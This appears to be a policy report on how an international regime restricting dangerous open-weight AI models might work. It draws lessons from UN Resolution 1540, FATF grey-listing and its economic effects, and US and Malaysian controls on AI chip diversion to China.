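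With 66 possible donors and five requests, a shortage of listed donors cannot be the main problem. A ministry has to know what it lacks before it can ask for help, and the countries with the fewest specialists are the least able to write a convincing request. They may also doubt that asking is worth it. The Stimson Center found that states had difficulty getting help through the committee's matching system, and in March 2024 several Council members acknowledged that the system still had problems.

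The committee approved changes to speed up the system that November. It is hard to judge whether they worked, because neither the chair's statement of October 2025 nor the committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2022) gives the number of requests that donors met. This omission is strange, since the committee's main service to poor states is finding them help. A release regime should publish the date of each request, the date help arrived and how the state used it.

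Much of the practical help consists of short courses. In February 2026, India and UNODA held a four-day course for just over 20 officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania and Viet Nam, or a little more than two officials per country. Four days might be enough to teach an official how to fill in a form, but not how to tell whether one model file was derived from another.

The committee is short of people too. In March 2026 the United States had to brief the Council on the committee's work because the Council had not yet appointed that year's committee chairs. Council members also asked for vacancies in the group of experts to be filled. UN agencies and regional coordinators who met that month said money for such assistance was increasingly scarce. Without new money from donors, a release regime would compete for the same funds and the same few officials.

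### Goods, know-how and files

The resolution already covers some intangible items. *Resolution 1540 and the African Continental Free Trade Area* (UNODA and SAIIA, 2023) sets out the resolution's definition of "related materials", which includes technology as well as substances and equipment, provided that a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers them and that someone could use them to develop, make or use a weapon. When an engineer emails the design of a centrifuge part to a buyer abroad, export-control officials call this an intangible technology transfer. Such transfers are the closest match in the resolution to sending model weights.

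Officials find such transfers much harder to control than goods. When South African authorities investigated two companies linked to the Khan network, they found equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at one of them, and import and export documents for a machine with nuclear uses. The equipment was bulky, a factory had made it and a shipper had filled in forms for it. Seizing it took it away from the network, but if police seize a disk with a model on it, the owner may still have several copies.

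Even an emailed design differs from an open-weight model, because the company that owns the design wants to keep it secret. It limits access and can tell investigators who opened the file, so a small ministry can do a good deal by visiting a few companies and checking their procedures. A company that publishes weights wants strangers to copy them. Controls on intangible transfers therefore suit closed weights that a company licenses privately or a thief steals, but they do little to restrict a model that anyone can download.

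Large companies help to make up for weak customs services, at least for physical goods. The logistics company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told UNODA in March 2026 that it screens its shipments, customers and suppliers, including against UN, American and European sanctions lists. These checks give some protection even to countries whose customs officers don't inspect parcels. Hugging Face and the main cloud companies could play a similar part for model weights, but their checks would be easier to avoid, because people can send model files directly to each other without the carrier that a smuggled centrifuge needs.

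Because the resolution's definition refers to national control lists, a government that put model weights on its own list might argue that a model able to help design a pathogen is already covered. The argument would be weak, since people use general-purpose models overwhelmingly for other things, and one country's list would be a poor basis for every other country's duties. Still, a release regime could start as a new interpretation of the resolution, which would leave small states with no treaty to negotiate or refuse.

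### Legislating for states that had no vote

Resolution 1540 bound governments without the usual steps of signing and ratifying a treaty, because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council issue binding decisions on threats to peace. In 2004 the UN had 191 members and the Council had 15, so 176 governments were required to legislate without having voted on the resolution.

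The drafting gave them further reason to complain. According to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the United States circulated a text in December 2003, and the five permanent members discussed it for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members or the public. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the proposal became a code of conduct that the five could agree on. All five have nuclear weapons, and a resolution about non-state actors did not limit their own arsenals.

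The defense of using a resolution instead of a treaty rests on the Khan network, which was reportedly active in more than 30 countries. UNODA and SAIIA explain that the network falsified the certificates that name a product's final user, bought parts from suppliers who sometimes did not know what the parts were for, and moved goods through ports with weak controls. A treaty would have bound only the countries that joined, and the network could have moved its business to the others. A treaty would also have taken longer. The resolution took less than five months from the first American draft to the vote, and Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that treaty-making is usually slow by comparison.

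The resolution also provides that none of its obligations may alter states' rights and duties under the main nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. Most governments had already agreed in principle that these weapons should not spread, so the Council was mainly telling them to pass laws to that effect.

The defense seems too strong to dismiss in the case of nuclear smuggling. A port that accepts false certificates helps the network reach all its buyers, and a physical supply chain has few enough links that breaking one can interrupt it. The argument applies to model weights mainly when the hubs withdrew the model before many people had copied it.

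The problem of binding states without their consent would also be worse for open weights than under Resolution 1540. No treaty on open-weight models exists, so the Council would be creating the rule as well as the duty to enforce it. The United States and China could each veto a text that hurt their own developers, while Ghana would have no veto to protect its universities. If the Council took this route, it could at least limit the binding part to a short list of models and let states without model hosts or AI chips meet their duty with a simple law.

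### What silence has cost

In June 2024, the committee wrote to the eight states that have never reported, and its chair held bilateral meetings with several of them that year. The committee wrote again in September 2025 and repeated that it was ready to help. None of the eight had sent a report by that November.

The Council does not appear to have punished any state for failing to report. The resolution does not authorize force, and the committee describes cooperation and dialogue as cornerstones of its work. The Council imposed its heavy sanctions on North Korea under separate resolutions, in response to the country's own weapons programs. A state that does not report may miss out on some assistance, but the loss is probably small because so few requests go through the committee.

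This leniency has probably helped the committee collect reports, since a government that admits it has no export-control law faces no penalty and may be offered training. But it also gives a government with other priorities little reason to pass the law. Under the draft agreement on data centers, by contrast, a state that reported an unregistered cluster late would give the Executive Council evidence of a violation, so a ministry that feared the consequences might prefer to report nothing. A release regime could avoid this by promising not to penalize states for gaps they disclosed themselves, provided they accepted help in closing them.

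## The financial grey list and pressure on weak enforcers

Governments seem to have faced no penalty for ignoring the reporting request in Resolution 1540. But a government that neglects its controls on money laundering can lose foreign investment, even though the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which judges those controls, cannot fine or sanction anyone. FATF is a group of governments that the G7 founded in 1989. It has 38 members, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, according to Mondaq's *A Shift In Strategy From 'hygiene' To 'hunter'*. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its rules, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026), so about 160 of them have no vote on the rules they follow.

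A release regime could easily take the same form, with a few states that have developers and hubs setting rules for everyone else.

### From forty rules to a public list

The FATF's 40 Recommendations cover money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Experts from other governments check each country in a mutual evaluation. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains that they assess both technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, they check whether the country has the required laws, institutions and powers. For effectiveness, they judge the country against 11 outcomes and rate it high, substantial, moderate or low. The 1540 Committee's matrix has no comparable rating of effectiveness.

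| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The FATF sets a timetable, and the government sends laws and data | At least six months |
| Visit | About five experts question officials and companies | About ten working days |
| Report | The experts and the government argue over a draft, and the FATF's members settle the text | At least 27 weeks |
| Roadmap | The government carries out the most important reforms | Three years |

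The first three times come from *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank study, and the last comes from The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

Rating a country's effectiveness takes a lot of work. In Canada, the experts stayed three weeks, held more than 80 sessions and interviewed about 700 people, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s AML Report Card* (2026). If each person spent one day preparing and attending, the interviews took up 700 working days, or about three years of one person's time. A small country would have fewer people to interview, but it would also find it harder to spare them from their usual work.

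A country with serious weaknesses may go on the grey list, the FATF's public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and its government commits to an action plan with deadlines. Iraq's plan, for example, requires better detection of informal money transfers, rules for cryptocurrency companies and more prosecutions, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*. The black list is for the most serious cases. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply tougher checks to business with Myanmar.

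The grey list had 22 names in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). The FATF added two and removed two in June, according to the US Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force’s June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026). It removed four more countries in October, leaving 18. Of those 18, only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are rich.

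The FATF's members make these decisions in a plenary meeting, where each has a de facto veto, according to U4, an anti-corruption research center. Most members are high-income countries. Non-member governments take part through regional bodies.

### A penalty that banks and investors impose

A US bank that holds an account for a foreign bank must consider how well the foreign bank's home country controls money laundering, as The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains. Banks in small countries make and receive dollar payments through these correspondent accounts. The FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to everyone in a grey-listed country, and American law does not require it. The FATF also advises banks not to cut off whole classes of customers.

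A correspondent bank earns modest fees from a small foreign bank, so if a listing means more checks and a greater risk of fines, closing the account may be cheaper than keeping it. Lagarda and Verastegui add that many banks rate countries with automated systems that change a rating only when the FATF publishes its list. Investors may also treat the list as a quick guide to risk.

Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure the result in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They collected data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, but gaps in the data reduced the main calculation to 81, of which the FATF had listed 28.

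Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, such as slow growth or a poor credit rating. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 variables that might account for these problems, far too many for an ordinary regression, so they used lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to select the variables that predict capital inflows and again to select those that predict a listing. Then they estimated the effect of a listing while holding both groups constant.

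"The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows" found that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP, in a period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. South Africa's economy produces about $400 billion a year, or $100 billion a quarter, so a fall of this size would cost it $7.6 billion of inflows in a quarter, or 1.9% of its annual GDP.

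The estimate is also uncertain. Listings made up only 0.7% of the observations. When Kida and Paetzold counted only one quarter on either side of the announcement, the fall shrank to 4.8%, and when they counted four, it grew to 8.2%. A wider period includes investors who react early or late, but also more unrelated events.

Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect. Their data covered 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had listed, and inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For an economy the size of South Africa's, that would be $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a quarter. They also looked for a sudden break at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their figures cover only formal channels, so some of the money may have arrived by other routes.

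Some earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold review found little or no effect from listing. Kudrle found no systematic effect on banking in 38 tax havens. Balakina and colleagues found no consistent effect on total bank flows in 126 countries. Using records of payment messages, Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

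A listing probably reduces the money coming into a country, and the smaller estimate seems safer to plan with. It is based on more listed countries and better separates the effect of the listing from the effect of what investors already knew. Even a loss of 1.3% of quarterly GDP is a heavy penalty for a finance ministry, and the FATF can impose it without agreeing on any sanctions.

Some of the losses can also persist after a country leaves the list. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that only 40–70% of the lost inflows return, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed. A country that lost inflows worth 2% of quarterly GDP would still be missing 0.6–1.2% after doing everything the FATF asked.

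### South Africa's 32 months on the list

The FATF grey-listed South Africa in February 2023, even though the country is a member. *South Africa’s exit from the FATF grey list* (2025), a statement by the tax authority SARS, attributes the listing to weaknesses that grew worse during "state capture", the years when politically connected people corrupted public institutions.

South Africa had dealt with 20 of the 22 items in its action plan by early 2025, according to IFC Review's *South Africa removed from FATF increased monitoring list* (2025), and the last two and a final inspection took until October. The reforms included a General Laws Amendment Act on money laundering and terrorist financing. Baker McKenzie (2025), an international law firm, also mentions wider regulation of businesses, more information about who owns companies, stricter reporting and more enforcement capacity. The FATF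 removed the country from the list on 24 October 2025, after 32 months of work with its reviewers, according to the South African Treasury's *Treasury on South Africa South Africa exiting FATF greylist* (2025).

If each of the plan's 22 items kept three officials busy for all 32 months, the plan took roughly 22 × 3 × 32 ÷ 12 = 176 years of staff time. At $50,000 a year for each official, the government would have spent about $8.8 million. The number of officials and their pay are guesses, and the total leaves out what banks and companies spent on new checks. But even several times this amount would be small compared with a loss of $1.3 billion in inflows in a single quarter. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since foreign investors expect a return on their money, but a finance minister would clearly rather spend the money on the plan than lose the inflows.

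South Africa could draw on an experienced central bank and tax authority. Poorer countries have also completed their plans, but at very different speeds. Burkina Faso left the list on the same day as South Africa, after more than four years. Côte d'Ivoire took two years, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The plans differ, so these times can't be used to rank the governments.

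Mozambique is a better comparison because it faced both systems. It sent its first report under Resolution 1540 about 17 years late and faced no penalty for the delay. After the FATF listed it in 2022, it completed an entire action plan, which is far more work than a report, in about three years. Although different officials handled the two tasks and the FATF gave Mozambique a definite list of things to do, the threat to its access to foreign money is a plausible reason for the difference.

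A country that leaves the grey list remains under pressure. Baker McKenzie expected South Africa's next evaluation in 2026–2027 and warned that technical fixes alone would not prevent another listing.

### Easier rules for the poorest countries

Low-capacity states do badly in these evaluations almost by definition. In October 2026 the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that evaluators had given the lowest rating to 84% of the effectiveness outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries, as The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports. If the FATF had listed the countries with the worst ratings, it would have filled its list with countries that receive very little of the world's dirty money.

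Critics had made similar points for years. U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries* describes a small body of research arguing that richer countries still largely set the FATF's agenda and that the regional bodies' influence is unclear. It also reports calls for a more open listing process and more allowance for countries with low capacity.

In October 2024 the rules changed. A country that performs badly enough now gets priority for review, the step before a listing, if it passes one of three tests that FATF (2024) set out:

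- it is a member of the FATF;
- it is a high-income country with more than two banks;
- its financial sector has assets above $10 billion, measured by broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits).

Countries the United Nations classes as least developed are exempt from review unless the FATF agrees they pose a significant risk. If one comes under review, it may get two years to make progress before a decision. The FATF expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. AML Analytics' *New FATF president announces grey list changes for low income countries* (2024) reports that Elisa de Anda Madrazo, the FATF's president at the time, wanted to reduce the burden on poorer nations because a listing often hampers investment and borrowing.

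It is too early to tell whether the change has worked. None of the four countries that the FATF added to the grey list in 2026 is a least developed country. But the new rules apply only to the latest round of evaluations, and at least one of the four, Iraq, was evaluated in the previous round. In October 2026 the FATF also agreed to adapt its assessments of low-capacity countries to focus on the reforms that matter most.

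In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, called on the FATF to go further and set higher standards for the large financial centers through which much illicit money flows. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the United States, for example, received a low rating for openness about who owns companies. It was placed under enhanced follow-up, which means closer reporting, but not on the grey list. One low rating would not normally be enough for a listing, but a shell company in the United States can hide far more money than one in South Sudan, which is on the list.

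### One lax host is enough to spread a file

The best argument for pressing every state, however poor, to enforce the regime is that a single lax host can supply the world with a prohibited model. One server on a 10-gigabit-per-second line could send out 27,000 copies of a 4-gigabyte model in a day, or 77 copies of Kimi K3 compressed to 1.4 terabytes. A government that closed the server a week later would achieve very little.

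*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to estimate the value of partial enforcement. It considers someone who wants a restricted model and can try several independent routes, such as theft, a leak or a similar foreign release. If each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, the rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum.

The same formula can describe lax countries. Suppose ten countries tolerate mirrors, and someone relying on only one of them would take ten years on average to find the model. Each country then adds 0.1 a year to the rate of finding it.

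| Lax countries left | Combined rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1 year |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.1 years |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 years |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |

The first country to close its mirrors adds about 40 days to the wait, while going from five lax countries to one adds eight years. The ten-year figure is invented, and a real mirror would be much easier to find. That makes the pattern stronger, because a popular mirror in the last lax country would serve everyone within days.

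This supports the weak-link claim and also shows how little a regime could expect to gain by acting on it. Nearly all the benefit comes from the last few countries to comply, so a regime that succeeded with 180 governments and failed with ten might achieve almost nothing. The FATF has pressed governments for almost four decades and still has 18 countries on its grey list. Because a model file only needs to get through once, partial enforcement would help less than it does against money laundering, where a criminal has to move each new sum past the banks and a country that stops half of the transfers does some good.

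Commey also compares how long a restriction delays attackers and defenders. In his baseline, a sophisticated attacker finds an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average, and a defender with few resources after 1.43 years. By the end of the first year, about 61% of such attackers would have one, but only 50% of the defenders. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. He warns that they do not prove release is better, because opportunists with no other route would gain a great deal from it and nobody can recall the weights. A hospital or small bank in Ghana is the kind of defender he has in mind. If outside pressure forced Ghana to close every source of a model, the hospital might wait longer for a substitute than the people trying to break into its network.

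### Chips and the states that host them

A company would need a great many AI chips to offer Kimi K3 to thousands of customers. Someone could therefore run a prohibited model as a business in a state with big data centers and few supervisors, but not in a state that hosts a download mirror of the model's files and has no chips.

| Type of state | Could it spread a file? | Could it support large-scale use? | What outside pressure might achieve |
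|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, with no AI chips | Yes, with one server | No | Very little, unless it hosts one of the last mirrors |
| Low-capacity, with large data centers | Yes | Yes | A good deal, since it needs foreign chips and customers |
| Rich, with large data centers | Yes | Yes | A good deal in principle, but it can resist |

Pressure would do the most good on states with significant hosting, but by default it would probably fall on the least capable states. An evaluation that scored countries on their laws and trained staff would rank the poorest lowest, as the FATF's did, while powerful states would have a veto or allies with one. The penalty would also be uneven, since Lagarda and Verastegui find that the fall in inflows after grey-listing is concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

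Negotiators could copy the FATF's remedy by giving priority to states that have a capable developer, a major hub or more than 1,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. The hypothetical state with 1,264 chips would just qualify, but most low-capacity states would not. An exempt state would come under review only if someone found a widely used mirror there, and a direct request to the hosting company should come first. This would leave the last-mirror problem partly unsolved, but the regime would have that problem anyway, and the exemption would spare dozens of ministries a review that did not improve safety.

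An AI regime would also have less to threaten a poor state with than the financial grey list does. Every country needs dollars, but withholding AI chips would put strong pressure only on a government that has a hosting industry or hopes to build one.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes an International AI Organization that would formalize this kind of pressure. The organization would certify countries, while national regulators would license companies. It would check whether a country's rules and oversight met an international standard, much as the FATF does for money laundering and other bodies do for aviation and shipping.

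Participating states would penalize uncertified countries through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from those countries, and could also refuse to export specialized hardware to them. A state might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate, so each new member would increase the economic loss from staying outside.

The proposal deals with civilian AI in general, so a release regime would have to decide what to certify. A sensible test for a small state would be whether it has a law that makes hosts remove listed models, an official who sends the notices, and records of how hosts respond. A country could meet this test with two or three staff.

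The export restriction fits the weak-link argument fairly well, because it affects places that want many chips, but the import ban fits it badly. Clothing makes up most of Bangladesh's exports. If a factory there used an AI program to plan its orders, a broad reading of the ban could cover its shirts, and garment workers would suffer because their government had failed to supervise a few servers. A narrow reading would limit the ban to AI services and products that contain AI. This would be fairer, but it would put little pressure on poor countries, which export these much less often.

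Certification would at least be more predictable than the draft agreement's penalties, which its Executive Council could choose case by case, because a government would know the standard in advance and could prepare for it. But banks and investors might also penalize the country if they took the loss of a certificate as a general sign of bad government.

### What pressure changes

Pressure changes laws. According to a summary of an FATF study by Napier AI, a software company, 76% of the countries assessed had satisfactorily put the 40 Recommendations in place. Nyman Gibson Miralis' *About the FATF*, a law firm's digest of FATF material, reports that 15 grey-listed countries improved their supervision and how private companies applied the rules. These are the FATF's findings about its own work, but they are consistent with the experience of South Africa, Mozambique and Côte d'Ivoire.

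Grey-listing changes practice much less. FST reports that 97% of 120 countries the FATF assessed had low or moderate ratings for how well private companies prevented money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Pressure can also fail outright, as in Vietnam, where the action plan is overdue. The FATF has said it will consider further steps if it sees no real improvement there by February 2027.

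Formal compliance would achieve even less in a release regime than it does in financial regulation. If a bank misses a suspicious payment but keeps the records a new law requires, the police can still use those records later. A law against hosting a model is useless unless someone enforces it before copies spread. A government under pressure would still pass the law first, because foreign evaluators can read a statute more easily than they can judge a ministry's daily work.

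Listing often harms people who weren't responsible for the failure. Importers lose credit when a foreign bank closes an account, and families may find it harder to receive money from relatives abroad. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite work by De Koker and colleagues that links listing to reductions in development aid and multilateral lending. Governments can add to the damage by trying too hard to please evaluators. In September 2026, during Sri Lanka's evaluation, the UN's coordinator there, Marc-André Franche, warned against blanket restrictions on civil society groups, according to Daily FT's *UN warns Sri Lanka risks failing FATF test with blanket curbs* (2026). A ministry afraid of losing a certificate might likewise block all of Hugging Face to show that it took the risk from one model seriously.

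Companies could do the same without being ordered to. If a regime put Ghana on a public list, a model hub or a cloud company might find it cheaper to refuse all Ghanaian customers than to check each one, as some correspondent banks have done with small foreign banks. The regime could tell companies not to do this, but the FATF already gives banks that advice and inflows to listed countries still fall.

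## Malaysia and outside pressure over AI chips

A model hub might drop all of a country's customers to avoid checking each one. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, has already done something similar. In November 2026 it told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). The United States had just begun to require licenses for these shipments because it suspected companies were sending restricted chips on to China.

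Malaysia is an upper-middle-income country with a large data-center industry, and chips are physical goods that customs officers can seize. Its case is therefore good evidence of how a supplier can pressure a host country, but much weaker evidence of what a poor government could do about model files.

### Johor's data centers

Since 2021 Malaysia has approved about RM385.7 billion ($93 billion) of investment in data centers and AI infrastructure. Most of it is in the Klang Valley around Kuala Lumpur and in Johor, the state next to Singapore. By November 2026, 55 of the country's 117 approved data center projects were in operation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026).

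*Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, in The Straits Times, reports industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. The estimates are rough because Malaysian rules do not require data centers to name their end users.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A Chinese company can get around this by having an intermediary import chips into Malaysia and ship them on to China, a practice officials call diversion. It can also rent chips that stay in Johor and use them over the internet.

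Suspicion of Malaysia grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. US authorities began to investigate whether DeepSeek had obtained chips through third parties in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. On 27 February Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading a supplier about who would use its servers. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. CNA's *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore* reports that officials did not yet know whether the servers had stayed there.

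Malaysia's trade minister at the time cited the country's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 as its safeguard against smuggling. Four months later his ministry said that AI servers were not controlled items under the act and data centers could lease their capacity as they chose.

### The diffusion rule and model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had published a much broader control, known as the AI diffusion rule. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries could buy unlimited advanced chips. The bureau would normally refuse sales to Macau and to 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Every other country, including Malaysia, had a default national allocation of chips.

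That allocation was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,840 (990 × 16), so the allocation equaled roughly 50,000 H100s. A country could get up to twice as much by making security commitments to the US government. The limit mattered to Malaysia, but the hypothetical state with 1,264 chips would have used under 3% of its allocation.

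The rule also covered model weights. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), companies would have needed a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the destination country, and the bureau would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The rule extended this control to some closed models that foreign companies trained with American technology. Published weights were exempt.

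China's October 2026 draft also uses 10^26 as one of its thresholds, but the draft covers open weights as well. The American exemption for open weights made practical sense, since a company that publishes weights has no list of recipients to submit for a license. But the American rule would not have helped Malaysia deal with a dangerous open model or required it to act on one.

The bureau never enforced the rule. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, amid protests from industry and US allies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026 and also removed the control on closed weights.

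### A permit to leave but none to enter

In July 2025 Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin or moving them through the country. Evertiq's *Malaysia imposes trade permits for AI chips of US origin* (2025) reports that companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The notice requirement covers goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items, which presumably let the ministry act without first amending the list.

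Malaysia had good reason to hurry because President Trump had announced a 25% tariff on its exports the week before. He also warned Malaysia and other countries in letters about goods rerouted through third countries. An analyst at TA Securities said in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that the ministry was trying to avoid becoming a target of US chip controls.

Wong describes the permit as covering chips both entering and leaving Malaysia. But the ministry later said, in a statement carried by CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, that companies could import AI chips without a permit or license.

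Without a record of which chips arrived, officials cannot tell from an inspection whether any are missing. They have to catch the chips as they leave the country, and a smuggler who declares AI servers as ordinary electronics will look much like the many lawful electronics exporters at the same airport.

In October 2025 Malaysia accepted further terms in a trade agreement with the United States. Article 5.2 covers alignment with American export controls. Under Article 5.1, when the United States notifies Malaysia that it has restricted imports from a third country, Malaysia may adopt measures of equivalent effect or agree on a timeline for addressing the concern. Malaysia's trade ministry says the two governments would discuss any action first, and that Malaysia would have to act only on concerns it shared.

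This has not reassured everyone in Malaysia. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, a member of parliament asks whether Malaysia would have to sanction China if the United States did. China was Malaysia's largest trading partner in 2025, with 17.7% of its trade.

### The American rules of 2026

In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sellers needed a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The requirement dated from 2023, but the withdrawal of the diffusion rule had left some doubt about it (Crowell & Moring, 2026). On paper, therefore, a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary.

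In November, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix, became the center of a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive briefly lost his job. Megaspeed had reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026. The US government was investigating whether some had gone to China.

Since 19 November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. For other buyers, the bureau considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with American enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*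 (2026). A Malaysian company that has done nothing wrong could therefore lose a shipment because its government enforces export controls poorly.

The rule also covers rented chips. A seller needs a license to supply any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. In the hypothetical state, the commercial data center with 1,000 H100s would exceed this limit if it rented a little over three-quarters of them to a Chinese company. It would then need American permission, whatever its own government thought of the deal.

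Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The text of the rule is narrower than the account in The Rakyat Post, which describes the deadline as applying to Malaysian operators generally. Some executives in the region complained that the bureau had not explained how to apply.

Sellers must find out how a foreign data center checks its customers and whether Chinese companies own or control any of those customers. If the data center will not provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know that the chips are for a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This moves much of the enforcement from governments to companies, which may find it easier to stop selling.

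The bureau also now maintains that the 2023 control always applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, and it advises anyone who broke the rule to report it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's assertions about earlier deals contestable. If the bureau is right, a Malaysian data center could have followed its own ministry's June 2025 guidance and still have broken American law.

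Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also consider import restrictions, further chip licensing and a lower status in the US export-control system for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may also blacklist the people and companies involved. US officials may find it hard to tell a government that cannot detect evasion from one that tolerates it.

### What investigators have established

On 23 November the bureau added seven companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that the bureau cited a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. The bureau acted on a finding of risk, whereas a Malaysian prosecutor would have to prove that someone had broken a law, and this difference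 explains much of the disagreement between the two governments.

| Case | What is documented | What is not established |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport in June and October 2026 | Customs found 102 servers with advanced AI chips under false declarations | The type of chip and the final destination |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia chips in Shanghai | The manufacturer traced its serial numbers to a Malaysian buyer | Who moved it to China, and how |
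| 917 servers bought in Singapore in 2024 and 2025 | Prosecutors charged five people and six companies in the wider case | Guilt, and where the servers ended up |
| Megaspeed's purchases | The United States blacklisted the company | Whether any of its chips left Malaysia unlawfully |

The Shanghai rack is the best evidence that a restricted system reached China through a Malaysian buyer. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled it, said it shipped the rack lawfully as a sample in late 2025, with the necessary export permits and an agreement against resale to restricted destinations. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) describes Malaysia as having no specific law against re-exporting chips. But Malaysia's permit requirement was already in force in late 2025, so whoever shipped the rack out of the country should have applied for a permit.

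A rack of this kind has about 20 terabytes of chip memory, enough to hold fourteen copies of Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter. Anyone who obtained such a rack could run a very large open model for many users.

The airport seizures prove that smugglers used Malaysia, but not that they were supplying China. Customs officers found 72 servers worth about $13 million in June and 30 worth about $12 million in October. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials linked the same network to at least five cases worth more than $25 million, so these two seizures account for nearly all of that value.

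At 2025 prices, $25 million would buy about 800 H100s. Megaspeed's reported purchases were worth 190 times as much. Nobody has shown publicly that any of those chips went to China, but if even 1% had, that would be more than customs seized from the network. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia. Megaspeed denies illicit trading and says that inspections by American and Malaysian officials found no wrongdoing. The Malaysian trade ministry replied that its visits were routine and had cleared nobody.

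A separate allegation concerns renting chips. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* notes that YTL called reports that its data centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". According to the same article, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary had financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its equipment as collateral. The loan shows a business relationship, but it is not evidence that anyone smuggled chips.

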